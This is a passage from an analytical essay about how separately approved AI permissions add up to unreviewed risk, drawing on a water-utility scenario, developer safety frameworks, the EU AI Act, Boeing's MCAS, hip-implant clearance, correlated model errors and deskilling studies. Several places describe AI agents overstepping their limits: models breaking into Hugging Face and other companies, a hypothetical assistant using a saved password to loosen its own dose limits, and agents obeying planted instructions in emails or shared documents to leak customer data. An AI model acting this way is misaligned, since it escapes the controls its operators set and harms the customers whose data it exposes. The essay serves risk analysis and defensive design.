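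The Pentagon seems to have at least partly managed the change. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that it was no longer using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he is right, replacing the model for those purposes took less than nine months. Maven would be harder to replace, because it holds the data and screens that staff now work with. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop thought making it the military's main command platform would lock in Palantir "for a decade".

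Both changes would still replace one piece of software with another. To do the same targeting work without Maven, the 18th Airborne Corps might need a hundred times as many people, and it would have to train them before the software failed.

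## What a local risk review examines, and why each step passes

Some of the permissions in coding, finance and defence widened without review, but a careful reviewer would have approved many of the same steps. A local review assesses one system, one use or one change. It can be accurate about everything it covers and still pass a step that makes the combined permissions dangerous.

### Boundary, baseline and evidence

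A local review has a boundary between what the reviewer examines and what they take as given. Within that boundary, the reviewer compares the proposed change with a baseline and uses evidence such as tests, incident records or a supplier's documents to judge whether the change is safe.

When the water utility considers letting its assistant set chemical doses (step 6), the reviewer might examine only the dosing software, its limits and the pumps it controls. The baseline would be the plant as it runs now, with the assistant recommending doses. The evidence would be a year of recommendations that operators nearly always accepted. These choices are all reasonable, but if the baseline were the plant before it had any AI, the review would also have to cover the scripts that the assistant has been installing on office computers since step 4.

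The company that developed the model and the regulator that oversees drinking water also assess parts of this arrangement.

| Reviewer | Boundary | Baseline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model and its safeguards | Models it has already assessed | Capability tests and attempts to get round the safeguards |
| Utility | Dosing at one plant | Dosing with the assistant's advice | Records of past recommendations and tests of the dose limits |
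| Water regulator | Treatment and water quality | Legal standards and the last inspection | Water samples and incident reports |

Suppose the developer, the utility and the regulator all do their jobs well. The developer shows that the model gives little help to someone building a weapon, the utility shows that its dose limits block extreme doses, and the regulator shows that the water meets its standards. One of the assistant's scripts runs on a computer that holds an engineer's saved password, and the assistant can use that password to change the dose limits that are supposed to restrain it. All three reports are accurate, but none covers this problem, because the developer does not know that the utility has dose limits, the utility's dosing reviewer has no reason to look at office computers, and the regulator only samples water.

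### What developers' safety frameworks measure

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out how they test models for severe risks and what protections they add. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed capability thresholds as a common element. These are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds protections.

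Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks, for large-scale manipulation and for the automation of AI research. The company normally does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if it is materially more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. It measures the improvement from the last version it fully assessed, so small improvements over several versions should add up.

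OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, sorts models into tiers by capability. The severe harms it covers include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If one model contributed to 200 accidents at different companies, each costing $10 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no single accident would come near the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which remains the foundation of the company's approach, also tracks categories of capability.

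OpenAI has begun to consider where its models run as well as what they can do. After its models broke into Hugging Face, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the older framework to reflect the environments where models operate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass to move from training to internal use and then to release. Reviewers ask whether the protections are enough for the model's "capabilities and access". But a customer who later gives the released model an administrator's password does not go back to OpenAI for another review.

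Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to measuring permissions. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply at first mainly to AI used inside AI companies, and perhaps later to AI used in governments and other high-stakes settings. A single water utility's assistant would fall far below the threshold, and the policy includes no method for assessing the assistants at hundreds of utilities together.

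Anthropic reports every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly released models. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed. Using those analysed models as the baseline should resist drift in the same way as Google DeepMind's baseline. But the document that accompanies a new model can count as an analysis, so a superficial one could move the baseline.

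None of these frameworks measures the total permissions that customers give the models. A bank may use a model to summarise letters while a utility lets the same model, with the same test scores, set chemical doses. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the related criticism that developers' frameworks specify what developers must do as capability rises but include little about who downstream may obtain that capability.

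Developers could hardly add up these permissions at present. When Anthropic studied autonomy, its researchers could see only individual tool calls from companies that build agents on its models. Many customers would also reasonably object if a supplier kept a map of their passwords and control systems. Outside scrutiny is limited in much the same way so far. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November, but their first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, according to the commentator Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

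Developers may also judge a model's risk by comparing it with competitors' models. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections. Anthropic allows similar reasoning, but if it plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. The reasoning can be correct for each release, since a criminal who cannot use one model may use another. But each model released on these grounds gives the next company another example to cite.

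### How the EU AI Act classifies a use

The requirements in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, depend more on what people use a system for. Many of the strictest, including risk management, logging and human oversight, apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that other EU safety laws cover. The others have uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as serving as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

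Classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, according to draft guidelines the European Commission published in May (European Commission, 2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that this is the purpose the provider states in its instructions and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider of a general-purpose assistant cannot avoid the high-risk class just by leaving the purpose vague, because the Commission would class the assistant as high-risk if high-risk uses are reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not "expressly and consistently excluded" them (Jones Day, 2026). The guidelines are not binding. The final version is planned for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

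It is unclear whether the water utility's assistant would be high-risk at step 6. A dosing fault could endanger health, which fits the Act's general definition of a safety component. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect people or equipment and that the infrastructure does not need to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A treatment plant does need dosing to function, so the assistant may fall outside that description. The Commission has also resisted pressure to interpret the high-risk class broadly, according to the law firm William Fry.

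Article 6(3) exempts some of the uses in Annex III if they pose no significant risk of harm. It can cover systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, check past decisions for inconsistencies or prepare material for someone's assessment. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and documents its reasons.

At step 5, the supplier might argue that the assistant only prepares information for an operator. That could describe the design accurately but would be misleading for a plant where the operator accepts every recommendation. The exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence decisions, but a supplier judging this before a sale may not know how much the system will influence them.

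Under the Act, if a deployer gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, the deployer takes on the provider's duties. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either alters the intended purpose or affects compliance with the requirements. Changes are therefore compared with the original assessment, however many small updates have followed. A permission can still grow without triggering a new assessment. If the instructions let the assistant set doses within limits that the utility chooses, the utility could widen those limits several times without changing the purpose.

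The draft guidelines also widen what an assessment covers. Arthur Cox reports that several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. This extends to agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose, so a supplier could not avoid the rules by splitting a dosing controller into five harmless-looking agents. But the guidelines would probably not treat the dosing software and the scripts on the office computers as one system, because they serve different purposes, even though the scripts could interfere with dosing.

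The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, as Addleshaw Goddard explains. The Act also largely exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, but public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. A private utility that took all six steps before December 2027 might therefore avoid these requirements for years.

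### How a sound review passes a step

Reviewers usually compare a proposal with the last approved state, because that is what exists and what staff understand. Suppose the utility at first lets the assistant move doses by up to 5 per cent from a standard setting, and each annual review widens the limit by a fifth. The first review raises it from 5 to 6 per cent, a modest change after a good year. After ten reviews the limit is 31 per cent, but nobody has assessed a change from 5 to 31. A reviewer who also compared each proposal with the original limit would have seen that the limit had doubled by the fourth review.

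In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this problem "shifting baseline syndrome". Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so they underestimated how far the stocks had fallen over the long run.

Reviewers also leave out other systems, often because they do not know about them or have no authority over them. The dosing reviewer left out the office scripts, and a reviewer at the tenth bond-holding firm would similarly have left out the other nine firms.

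Evidence may come from an easier task than the one under review. By step 6 the assistant has a year of good results, but an operator was checking its recommendations and may have corrected bad ones without recording a failure. The proposal is to remove the operator, and the record only shows how the assistant performs with one. More results of the same kind would not show how it performs alone.

A review may also ignore the later steps that a proposal makes more likely. For step 5, the utility must connect the assistant to live dosing data, and its operators get used to the advice, so step 6 becomes cheaper and more tempting. Suppose the expected harm is 10,000 dollars a year from step 5 and 200,000 from step 6, and taking step 5 raises the chance of step 6 from 10 to 50 per cent. Step 5 then adds 80,000 dollars a year in expected harm through step 6, eight times its direct harm.

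If whoever reviews step 6 will still be free to reject it, a reviewer who also holds it against step 5 may be counting the same harm twice. But the later reviewer won't have that freedom if, by then, nobody at the plant can work out a dose by hand or the utility has already let the extra operators go.

### Boeing's MCAS

While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing greatly increased the authority of flight-control software called MCAS. The MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on older 737s, which tends to push the nose up when the aircraft is already flying at a steep angle to the air. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

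In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when a steep angle and a high g-force occurred together, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and removed the g-force condition. The same stabiliser movement has less effect at low speeds, so Boeing also raised the maximum to about 2.5 degrees.

One faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS. If a pilot corrected the movement while the sensor was still wrong, MCAS could activate again five seconds later. The 2.5-degree limit therefore applied to each activation, not to the total movement, much as Knight Capital's small orders added up to billions of dollars. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

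Official reports support the criticism that Boeing expanded MCAS without a matching reassessment by the regulator. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) detailing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people responsible for approving the level of risk told the inspector general they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, had found in 2019 that Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted.

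Boeing had used a simulator to test how pilots would react if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these tests did not include the failures that could cause such a movement, such as a false angle reading. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off other warnings, so the crews had to understand several problems at once. The pilots in Boeing's tests had an easier task because MCAS was the only thing going wrong.

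Much of this was normal practice. Indonesia's investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were wrong but consistent with industry guidelines, and that the use of a single sensor had met all certification requirements. The international panel criticised the rules for new versions of existing aircraft for concentrating on what has changed, and recommended that regulators evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

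MCAS is an imperfect guide to AI permissions. It followed fixed rules, so engineers could have worked out exactly how it would respond to a false reading, which they cannot fully do for a language model. Its authority also grew fourfold in one redesign rather than gradually. Concealment also played a part. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them. A wider review boundary helps when the reviewer is not looking at the right system, but it may do little when the applicant has misled the reviewer.

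### Hip implants and clearance by equivalence

Medical devices are a better example of slow drift. Since 1976, US manufacturers have brought many devices to market through a route called 510(k), by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety and effectiveness. The manufacturer usually doesn't need to run a clinical trial. The older device may itself have been cleared as equivalent to a still older one.

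In a long chain, each step can be similar enough to the one before it even though the last step is very different from the first. A person may notice no difference between rooms at 20 and 20.5 degrees, or between 20.5 and 21, but a series of such rooms can lead to one at 40.

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, used this route for the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), traced the implant's claims of equivalence back through 95 devices and more than five decades. These included early metal-on-metal hips that had fallen out of use because too many patients needed them replaced. A reviewer who compared the ASR XL only with its immediate predecessors could miss that history.

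DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Registry data from England and Wales showed that about 13 per cent of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years. In 2011 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) route was not a reliable test of safety and effectiveness and recommended replacing it, though it did not claim that devices on the market were generally unsafe. The FDA kept the route but in 2016 began to require full approval for metal-on-metal total hips.

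A hip implant stays in the body for years, and its faults may take as long to appear, whereas a utility can often withdraw an AI permission the same day if it still has a fallback. The 510(k) chain also links different products, often from different manufacturers, while an organisation that extends an AI permission can examine the system's own logs. AI is harder to review in one respect, because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent without the customer doing anything, but an implant's design does not change after implantation.

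### The case for reviewing one step at a time

Without incremental review, regulators would approve far fewer products and organisations would struggle to change anything. The FDA clears around 3,000 devices a year through the 510(k) route and gives full approval to only a few dozen new ones. If all small improvements needed clinical trials, manufacturers would delay or abandon many of them, and patients would keep using worse devices.

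An organisation with ten AI systems faces a similar problem, because the systems form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. If a reviewer had to examine every combination before the utility could change a report template, staff would probably work around the reviews, as Gusto's engineers were starting to do with approval prompts.

Small steps also let an organisation learn things that no review could establish beforehand. If water quality becomes less stable after the utility changes only the dose limit, it has a good idea where to look for the cause, whereas if it had granted all six permissions on the same day, it would have to consider each one and their combinations. A comprehensive review before step 1 would have relied mostly on guesses about a system that nobody at the plant had used.

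Some weaknesses of local reviews are easy to fix. A reviewer can compare a new dose limit with the original one, as well as last year's, in a few minutes, and Google DeepMind and the EU already use an earlier full assessment as the baseline for later changes. A trial with deliberately wrong recommendations would provide better evidence for step 6 than another year of accepted advice. Widening the boundary is much harder because the reviewer needs information that belongs to other departments, suppliers and sometimes competitors.

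## How separately approved permissions add up

Suppose the water utility keeps granting permissions after step 6 until its AI agents hold forty, and a competent reviewer has approved each one. The total risk can still be larger than any reviewer realised. Small risks add up, some permissions are harmful only in combination, and a single fault can make many systems fail at once. The people who would take over when systems fail may also be too few or out of practice.

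### Adding up small risks

Each reviewer correctly estimates that a permission has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of causing a serious failure, which would cost $1 million. (The utility's figures here are all invented.) That is an average of one failure in 1,000 years, and few managers would consider it a reason to refuse.

Suppose the failures are independent, so one makes the others no more or less likely. Each permission then has a 0.999 chance of getting through the year without a failure. The chance that all forty do is 0.999 multiplied by itself forty times, and the chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

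1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.039

The utility therefore has about a 3.9 per cent chance, or one in 25, of a serious failure each year. Its expected loss, the average over many possible years, is 40 × 0.001 × $1 million, or $40,000 a year.

If the managers would accept a total chance of 1 per cent, they could approve ten permissions of this kind but not eleven, even though the review of the eleventh would look the same as the reviews of the first ten.

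A manager also needs to compare the total risk with the risk from whatever the AI replaced. If people doing the same forty jobs used to cause serious failures twice as often, the utility has become safer, even at a total risk of 3.9 per cent. A manager who adds up the AI's risks but forgets the risks it removed will reject permissions that would have helped.

### Harmful combinations

The 3.9 per cent includes only failures that a reviewer could find by looking at one permission. Forty permissions also form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2), and a forty-first would add 40 more.

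Most pairs are harmless. An agent that drafts shift reports doesn't become more dangerous when another agent orders pump parts. But suppose eight of the 780 pairs, about 1 per cent, could together cause a serious failure, and each of those pairs has a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so in a year. The utility's annual chance of at least one serious failure would rise from 3.9 to 7.7 per cent, even though all forty reviews would still be accurate.

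Some harmful combinations need three permissions. For example, the utility might let an agent read customers' accounts so it can help staff answer questions about bills. It might then let the agent read incoming emails, which anyone can send, and later let it send replies without staff checking them. An outsider can now email instructions to the agent, which may follow them and send back another customer's details.

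Any two of these permissions would be much safer than all three. If the agent could not send messages, a planted instruction might mislead staff, but the outsider would receive nothing. If it could not read outside text, it might still send a customer's details to the wrong person by mistake, but no outsider could direct it to. If it could not read private data, it would have no customer details to send. A reviewer who checked all 780 pairs of the forty permissions could therefore miss this danger, and checking every group of three would mean reviewing 9,880 combinations.

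A reviewer can find a combination already known to be harmful without checking 9,880 groups by hand. They can mark which permissions give access to private data, which bring in outside text and which send information out, then check whether any agent has all three. This is quick, but it won't reveal combinations nobody has thought of.

The three permissions may also belong to different agents. One agent could save summaries of customers' emails in a shared folder, a second could use the summaries to look up accounts, and a third could send the replies. If the first agent copies a planted instruction into a summary, the instruction may reach the other two agents, even though no agent has all three permissions.

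Agents may also get into systems they have no permission to enter, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Leo Simonovich of the energy-technology company Siemens Energy writes in the trade magazine POWER that separate incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each compromised several companies. An organisation therefore has to measure its exposure by the systems its agents can actually reach.

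### Common-cause failure

So far, the permissions have failed independently. Now suppose that a tenth of each permission's failures come from one fault that affects all forty, such as a bad update to the model behind the agents. Each permission then has a 0.09 per cent chance of failing separately and a 0.01 per cent chance of failing with all the others. These add up to 0.1 per cent, so the figure in every review is still correct.

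| | All failures independent | A tenth of failures come from a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of failure in each review | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss per year | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a year | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Chance that all forty fail in a year | 1 in 10¹²⁰ | 1 in 10,000 |

The expected loss stays the same because the shared fault changes only when failures happen. The fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year and would cost $40 million, so it contributes $4,000 a year to the expected loss. Separate failures contribute the other $36,000. The chance of any failure in a given year falls slightly, because some failures that would have happened in different years now happen together. A utility that judged its safety by counting years without an incident would think it had become safer.

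The shared fault makes very large losses much more likely. With independent failures, the utility would lose $3 million or more about once in 100,000 years, so with $10 million in reserves it could ignore the risk of running out of money. With the shared fault, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing $40 million, four times its reserves. The managers might reasonably accept that risk, but they cannot make that decision from the forty reviews alone.

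Engineers who assess nuclear plants use the same calculation and call it the beta-factor model. Beta, which is 10 per cent here, is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. In their assessments, common causes are the main reason that a plant's duplicate systems become unavailable. To find out which components might fail together, the engineers look for shared features such as design, installation, maintenance and surroundings.

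The model is crude, because a real fault would rarely affect everything. A bad update might ruin the agents' scripts without affecting their shift reports. The answer also depends directly on beta. If only 1 per cent of failures came from the shared fault, all forty would fail together once in 100,000 years, and if half did, once in 2,000 years. The utility cannot estimate beta from its own records, because a fault that rare has probably never happened there. It has to judge beta from what its systems have in common.

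The utility could limit the loss from a shared fault by using several models. If four unrelated models each ran ten permissions, a shared fault would usually cost $10 million instead of $40 million. Such faults would occur four times as often, about once in 2,500 years, so the expected loss would again stay the same, but the utility could survive a $10 million loss.

### How alike different models are

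The remedy works only if models from different suppliers are unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with answers from over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random picks. For a larger set of models, tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

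Models from the same company or with the same underlying design made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. A utility that chose the most accurate model from each of four suppliers would therefore get less protection than the calculation suggests.

This is also a problem when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, and a judge tended to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. This somewhat supports the concern that Anthropic's classifier may share its agent's weaknesses, although approving an action differs from marking a multiple-choice answer.

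Kim and colleagues also simulated employers hiring for the same job, each using AI to choose a quarter of the applicants to interview. If twenty employers chose at random and independently, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, about 20 per cent got none. Part of the difference is justified, because twenty careful recruiters would also agree that some applicants are unqualified. Still, an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way gains little by applying to more employers.

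Each employer may still be right to use the model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker while its correlated failures leave everyone worse off overall. The utility's reviewers are in much the same position if each recommends the most reliable model for a given job and all forty recommend the same model.

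Some evidence that AI models are similar is weaker than it looks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. But some models' training data may have included the answers to a few questions. Forecasters' errors can also be correlated without any shared fault. If two forecasters correctly give an event a 10 per cent chance and it then occurs, both have the same large error.

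*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects more broadly that a researcher who says models agree too much must first decide how much they ought to agree. Hard questions make many models fail even when they share no defect. The paper shows that conclusions can change drastically with the researcher's assumptions about difficulty and the choice of models to compare. Nobody can therefore simply use the 60 per cent from a multiple-choice test as beta for a water utility, although this doesn't mean that different models fail independently.

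Human operators also make correlated mistakes because they share training and written procedures. But forty operators are unlikely to start making the same mistake in the same minute, while forty AI agents could do so after an update. An AI system may therefore cause fewer failures than the people it replaced and still carry a higher risk of rare, severe failures.

### The Irreversibility Budget simulation

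Agents can also exceed a safe total without any fault, like the models that all sold the same bond. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated a company with fifty purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it ordered. The company was willing to have a total of $250,000 at risk in a trading day.

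Orders were usually smaller than the cap, with a median of about $15,000, and the company could recover on average 75 per cent of the value of a mistaken order. A $20,000 order therefore put about $5,000 at risk. On an ordinary day, the agents stayed within the company's tolerance. But when a supplier warned of a price increase, it made sense for every agent to buy immediately, and for a short period each was 100 times as likely to place an order.

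The local checks approved every order because each was within its agent's limits. In all 300 runs of the simulation, the total amount at risk still exceeded the company's tolerance. It averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000 instead of $250,000.

A manager could have predicted the trouble with simple multiplication. Fifty orders of $50,000 come to $2.5 million, and even after recovering 75 per cent the company would have $625,000 at risk. Dividing the tolerance equally between the agents would solve the problem, but it would leave each only $5,000. No agent could then make a large purchase, even on a day when the other 49 bought nothing.

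Mohammadi and Bindschaedler instead gave the agents a shared exposure budget. Before an order went ahead, a program outside the agents estimated the loss that might remain after any recovery, deducted it from the budget and blocked the order if too little was left. The estimate was deliberately cautious, at 52 per cent of the order's price ($10,400 for a $20,000 order), and the actual loss would be lower in 95 per cent of cases. The shared budget kept the total within the tolerance in all 300 runs, and on average the company had a little under half of its tolerance at risk.

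The researchers then changed the number of agents. With ten, the local checks were enough. With 200, the total reached 9.7 times the company's tolerance, and with 1,000 it reached 48 times, while the shared budget worked at every size. But the researchers kept the tolerance at $250,000 throughout. A company with twenty times as many agents might be large enough to risk twenty times as much, and then the total would be about 2.4 times its tolerance, as before. The figure of 48 is still relevant to a company that keeps approving agents one by one without asking whether it can bear a larger loss.

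Stopping the agents after losses appeared worked less well than reserving money beforehand. Total losses exceeded the tolerance by only 3 per cent when the company learned of them immediately, but reached 2.2 times the tolerance when it learned of them only at the end of the buying rush, because most of the orders had already gone through.

The shared budget also had drawbacks. It allowed all the ordinary orders before the price warning but only 14 per cent of those in the rush. If the price really was about to rise, blocking the other 86 per cent would have cost the company money. The rush also used up the budget, so the program blocked later orders, however useful, until the budget reset. Letting someone approve a limited number of exceptions allowed most of the later orders through, but added $75,000 of exposure, which the company had knowingly accepted.

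The budget worked only if the program estimated losses correctly. When it deducted half the proper amount, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32 per cent of runs. When it deducted four times the proper amount, only 5 per cent of the proposed spending went ahead. The company would soon notice an overestimate, because staff would complain about blocked orders, but an underestimate might go unnoticed until the losses occurred.

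Estimates that are right on an ordinary day can also be wrong in a crisis. In another test, the event that set off the buying also cut the share the company could recover from 75 to 25 per cent. This could happen if, for example, so many customers tried to cancel that the supplier stopped giving refunds. The company then exceeded its tolerance in 59 per cent of runs, while its records showed it was still within budget. Raising the deductions during the rush helped only if the program did so almost immediately. The budget also reduced the damage from agents that tried to evade the limits, but much less if they could disguise the kind of action they were taking.

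These results come from a simulation, so the 2.4 and the 48 are not any real company's losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler chose the order sizes, the recovery rates and the strength of the rush. They acknowledge that the main results make the budget look safer than it would be in practice, because they could supply the correct prices themselves. The simulation shows that individually correct checks can fail to limit a total, but this follows from arithmetic and would be true with other numbers. The simulation does not measure how often this happens to companies that use agents.

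The researchers searched 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests for evidence that real agents act together. In one test, agents with the same task tended to take the same kinds of action, but the task required those actions. The other test is more informative because its agents had different tasks, and some of them encountered the same planted instruction in a shared document or other resource. Across 35 such instructions, an average of 84 per cent of the agents that encountered one took the same outside action, such as sending a message. The researchers used a fixed list of words to identify these actions, which is a fairly rough method. Even so, a single document that many agents read could be a common cause of failure, whether or not the agents use the same model.

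### Loss of fallback

The forty reviews at the water utility may all rely on the same people. Suppose each reviewer notes that the three operators on duty can take over if the AI fails, which keeps the cost of a failure to $1 million. Each reviewer is correct, but three operators may be able to run only two of the forty systems by hand at once. If every further failure costs $5 million because nobody is free to deal with it, the shared fault costs $192 million instead of $40 million. The utility's expected loss then rises from $40,000 to about $55,000 a year.

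People may also lose the skill to take over. The best-known evidence for this among users of modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres used it only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

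The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI, over about three months before the software arrived and three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less focused and motivated when they work without it.

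Other explanations are possible, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or avoid it. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas anyway. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can make a large difference. The researchers also adjusted for some differences between the patients in the two periods but may have missed others.

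The study's results with the software on are another reason for caution. After the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when it was switched on, also less than the 28.4 per cent they had found without any AI a few months earlier. If the software helps at all, a loss of skill when working without it cannot easily explain why results with it were no better than before. Some change in the patients or the workload may have lowered detection rates both with and without the software.

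A later trial in Norway found no significant loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors' rate was 28.3 per cent before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after it was removed, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had AI. After it was removed, their rate was 36.3 per cent, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

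Both results could be true. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that working with AI may weaken a doctor's unassisted performance only temporarily. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped and worked without it for months. Alternatively, the Polish result may have had nothing to do with AI, or the Norwegian trial may have been too small to detect a modest decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and calls it an early signal.

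A temporary loss of skill would still matter to the water utility, because its operators would have to take over on the day the AI failed. The Norwegian figures average results over several months, so a poor first week might not show up in them. The utility's operators might also be worse off than either group of doctors. Even with AI, the doctors moved the camera and looked at the images themselves, but an operator may get no practice if the AI sets the doses.

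Some loss of unassisted skill may be worth accepting if the AI improves the work enough while it is in use. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. But Budzyń and colleagues note that the comparison could be misleading if the doctors who worked without AI had lost skill by using it on other days. Zhou replies that this is hard to establish without knowing which doctors had used AI before.

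For the utility, the answer also depends on how long the AI is likely to be unavailable. Simonovich says companies running critical infrastructure take months to discover and recover from cyberattacks. He may have a reason to overstate this, because his employer sells cybersecurity to such companies, but even a few weeks would be far longer than three operators could run dozens of systems by hand.

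## What a good record in low-stakes work proves

Before most of its six steps, the water utility's managers could have given the same reason: the assistant has worked so far, so they can trust it with more. The experienced users who let coding agents run unattended seem to reason in much the same way. The inference is sound if four premises hold:

- The new task resembles the old one.
- Somebody would have noticed any failures.
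- The system has not changed since it earned the record.
- The record is long enough for the harm at stake.

Suppose the assistant has drafted 10,000 reports and emails without a known error, and a manager cites this as a reason to let it set chemical doses. Writing a report has little in common with choosing a dose. Staff who skimmed the drafts may have missed mistakes, and the supplier may have replaced the model halfway through. An error rate that is acceptable in emails could be unacceptable when treating drinking water. A system might even behave well only while the stakes are low, and a clean record cannot rule this out, because such a system would produce the same record.

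### The rule of three

Simple arithmetic shows how much a clean record can establish by itself. If a system has a probability *p* of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

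The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* an upper bound at 95 per cent confidence because a system with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time.

For the 10,000 clean drafts, the bound is 0.03 per cent, or about one failure in 3,300. To lower the bound to one in a million, the utility would need three million clean trials of the same kind. At 20 doses a day, that would take about 410 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

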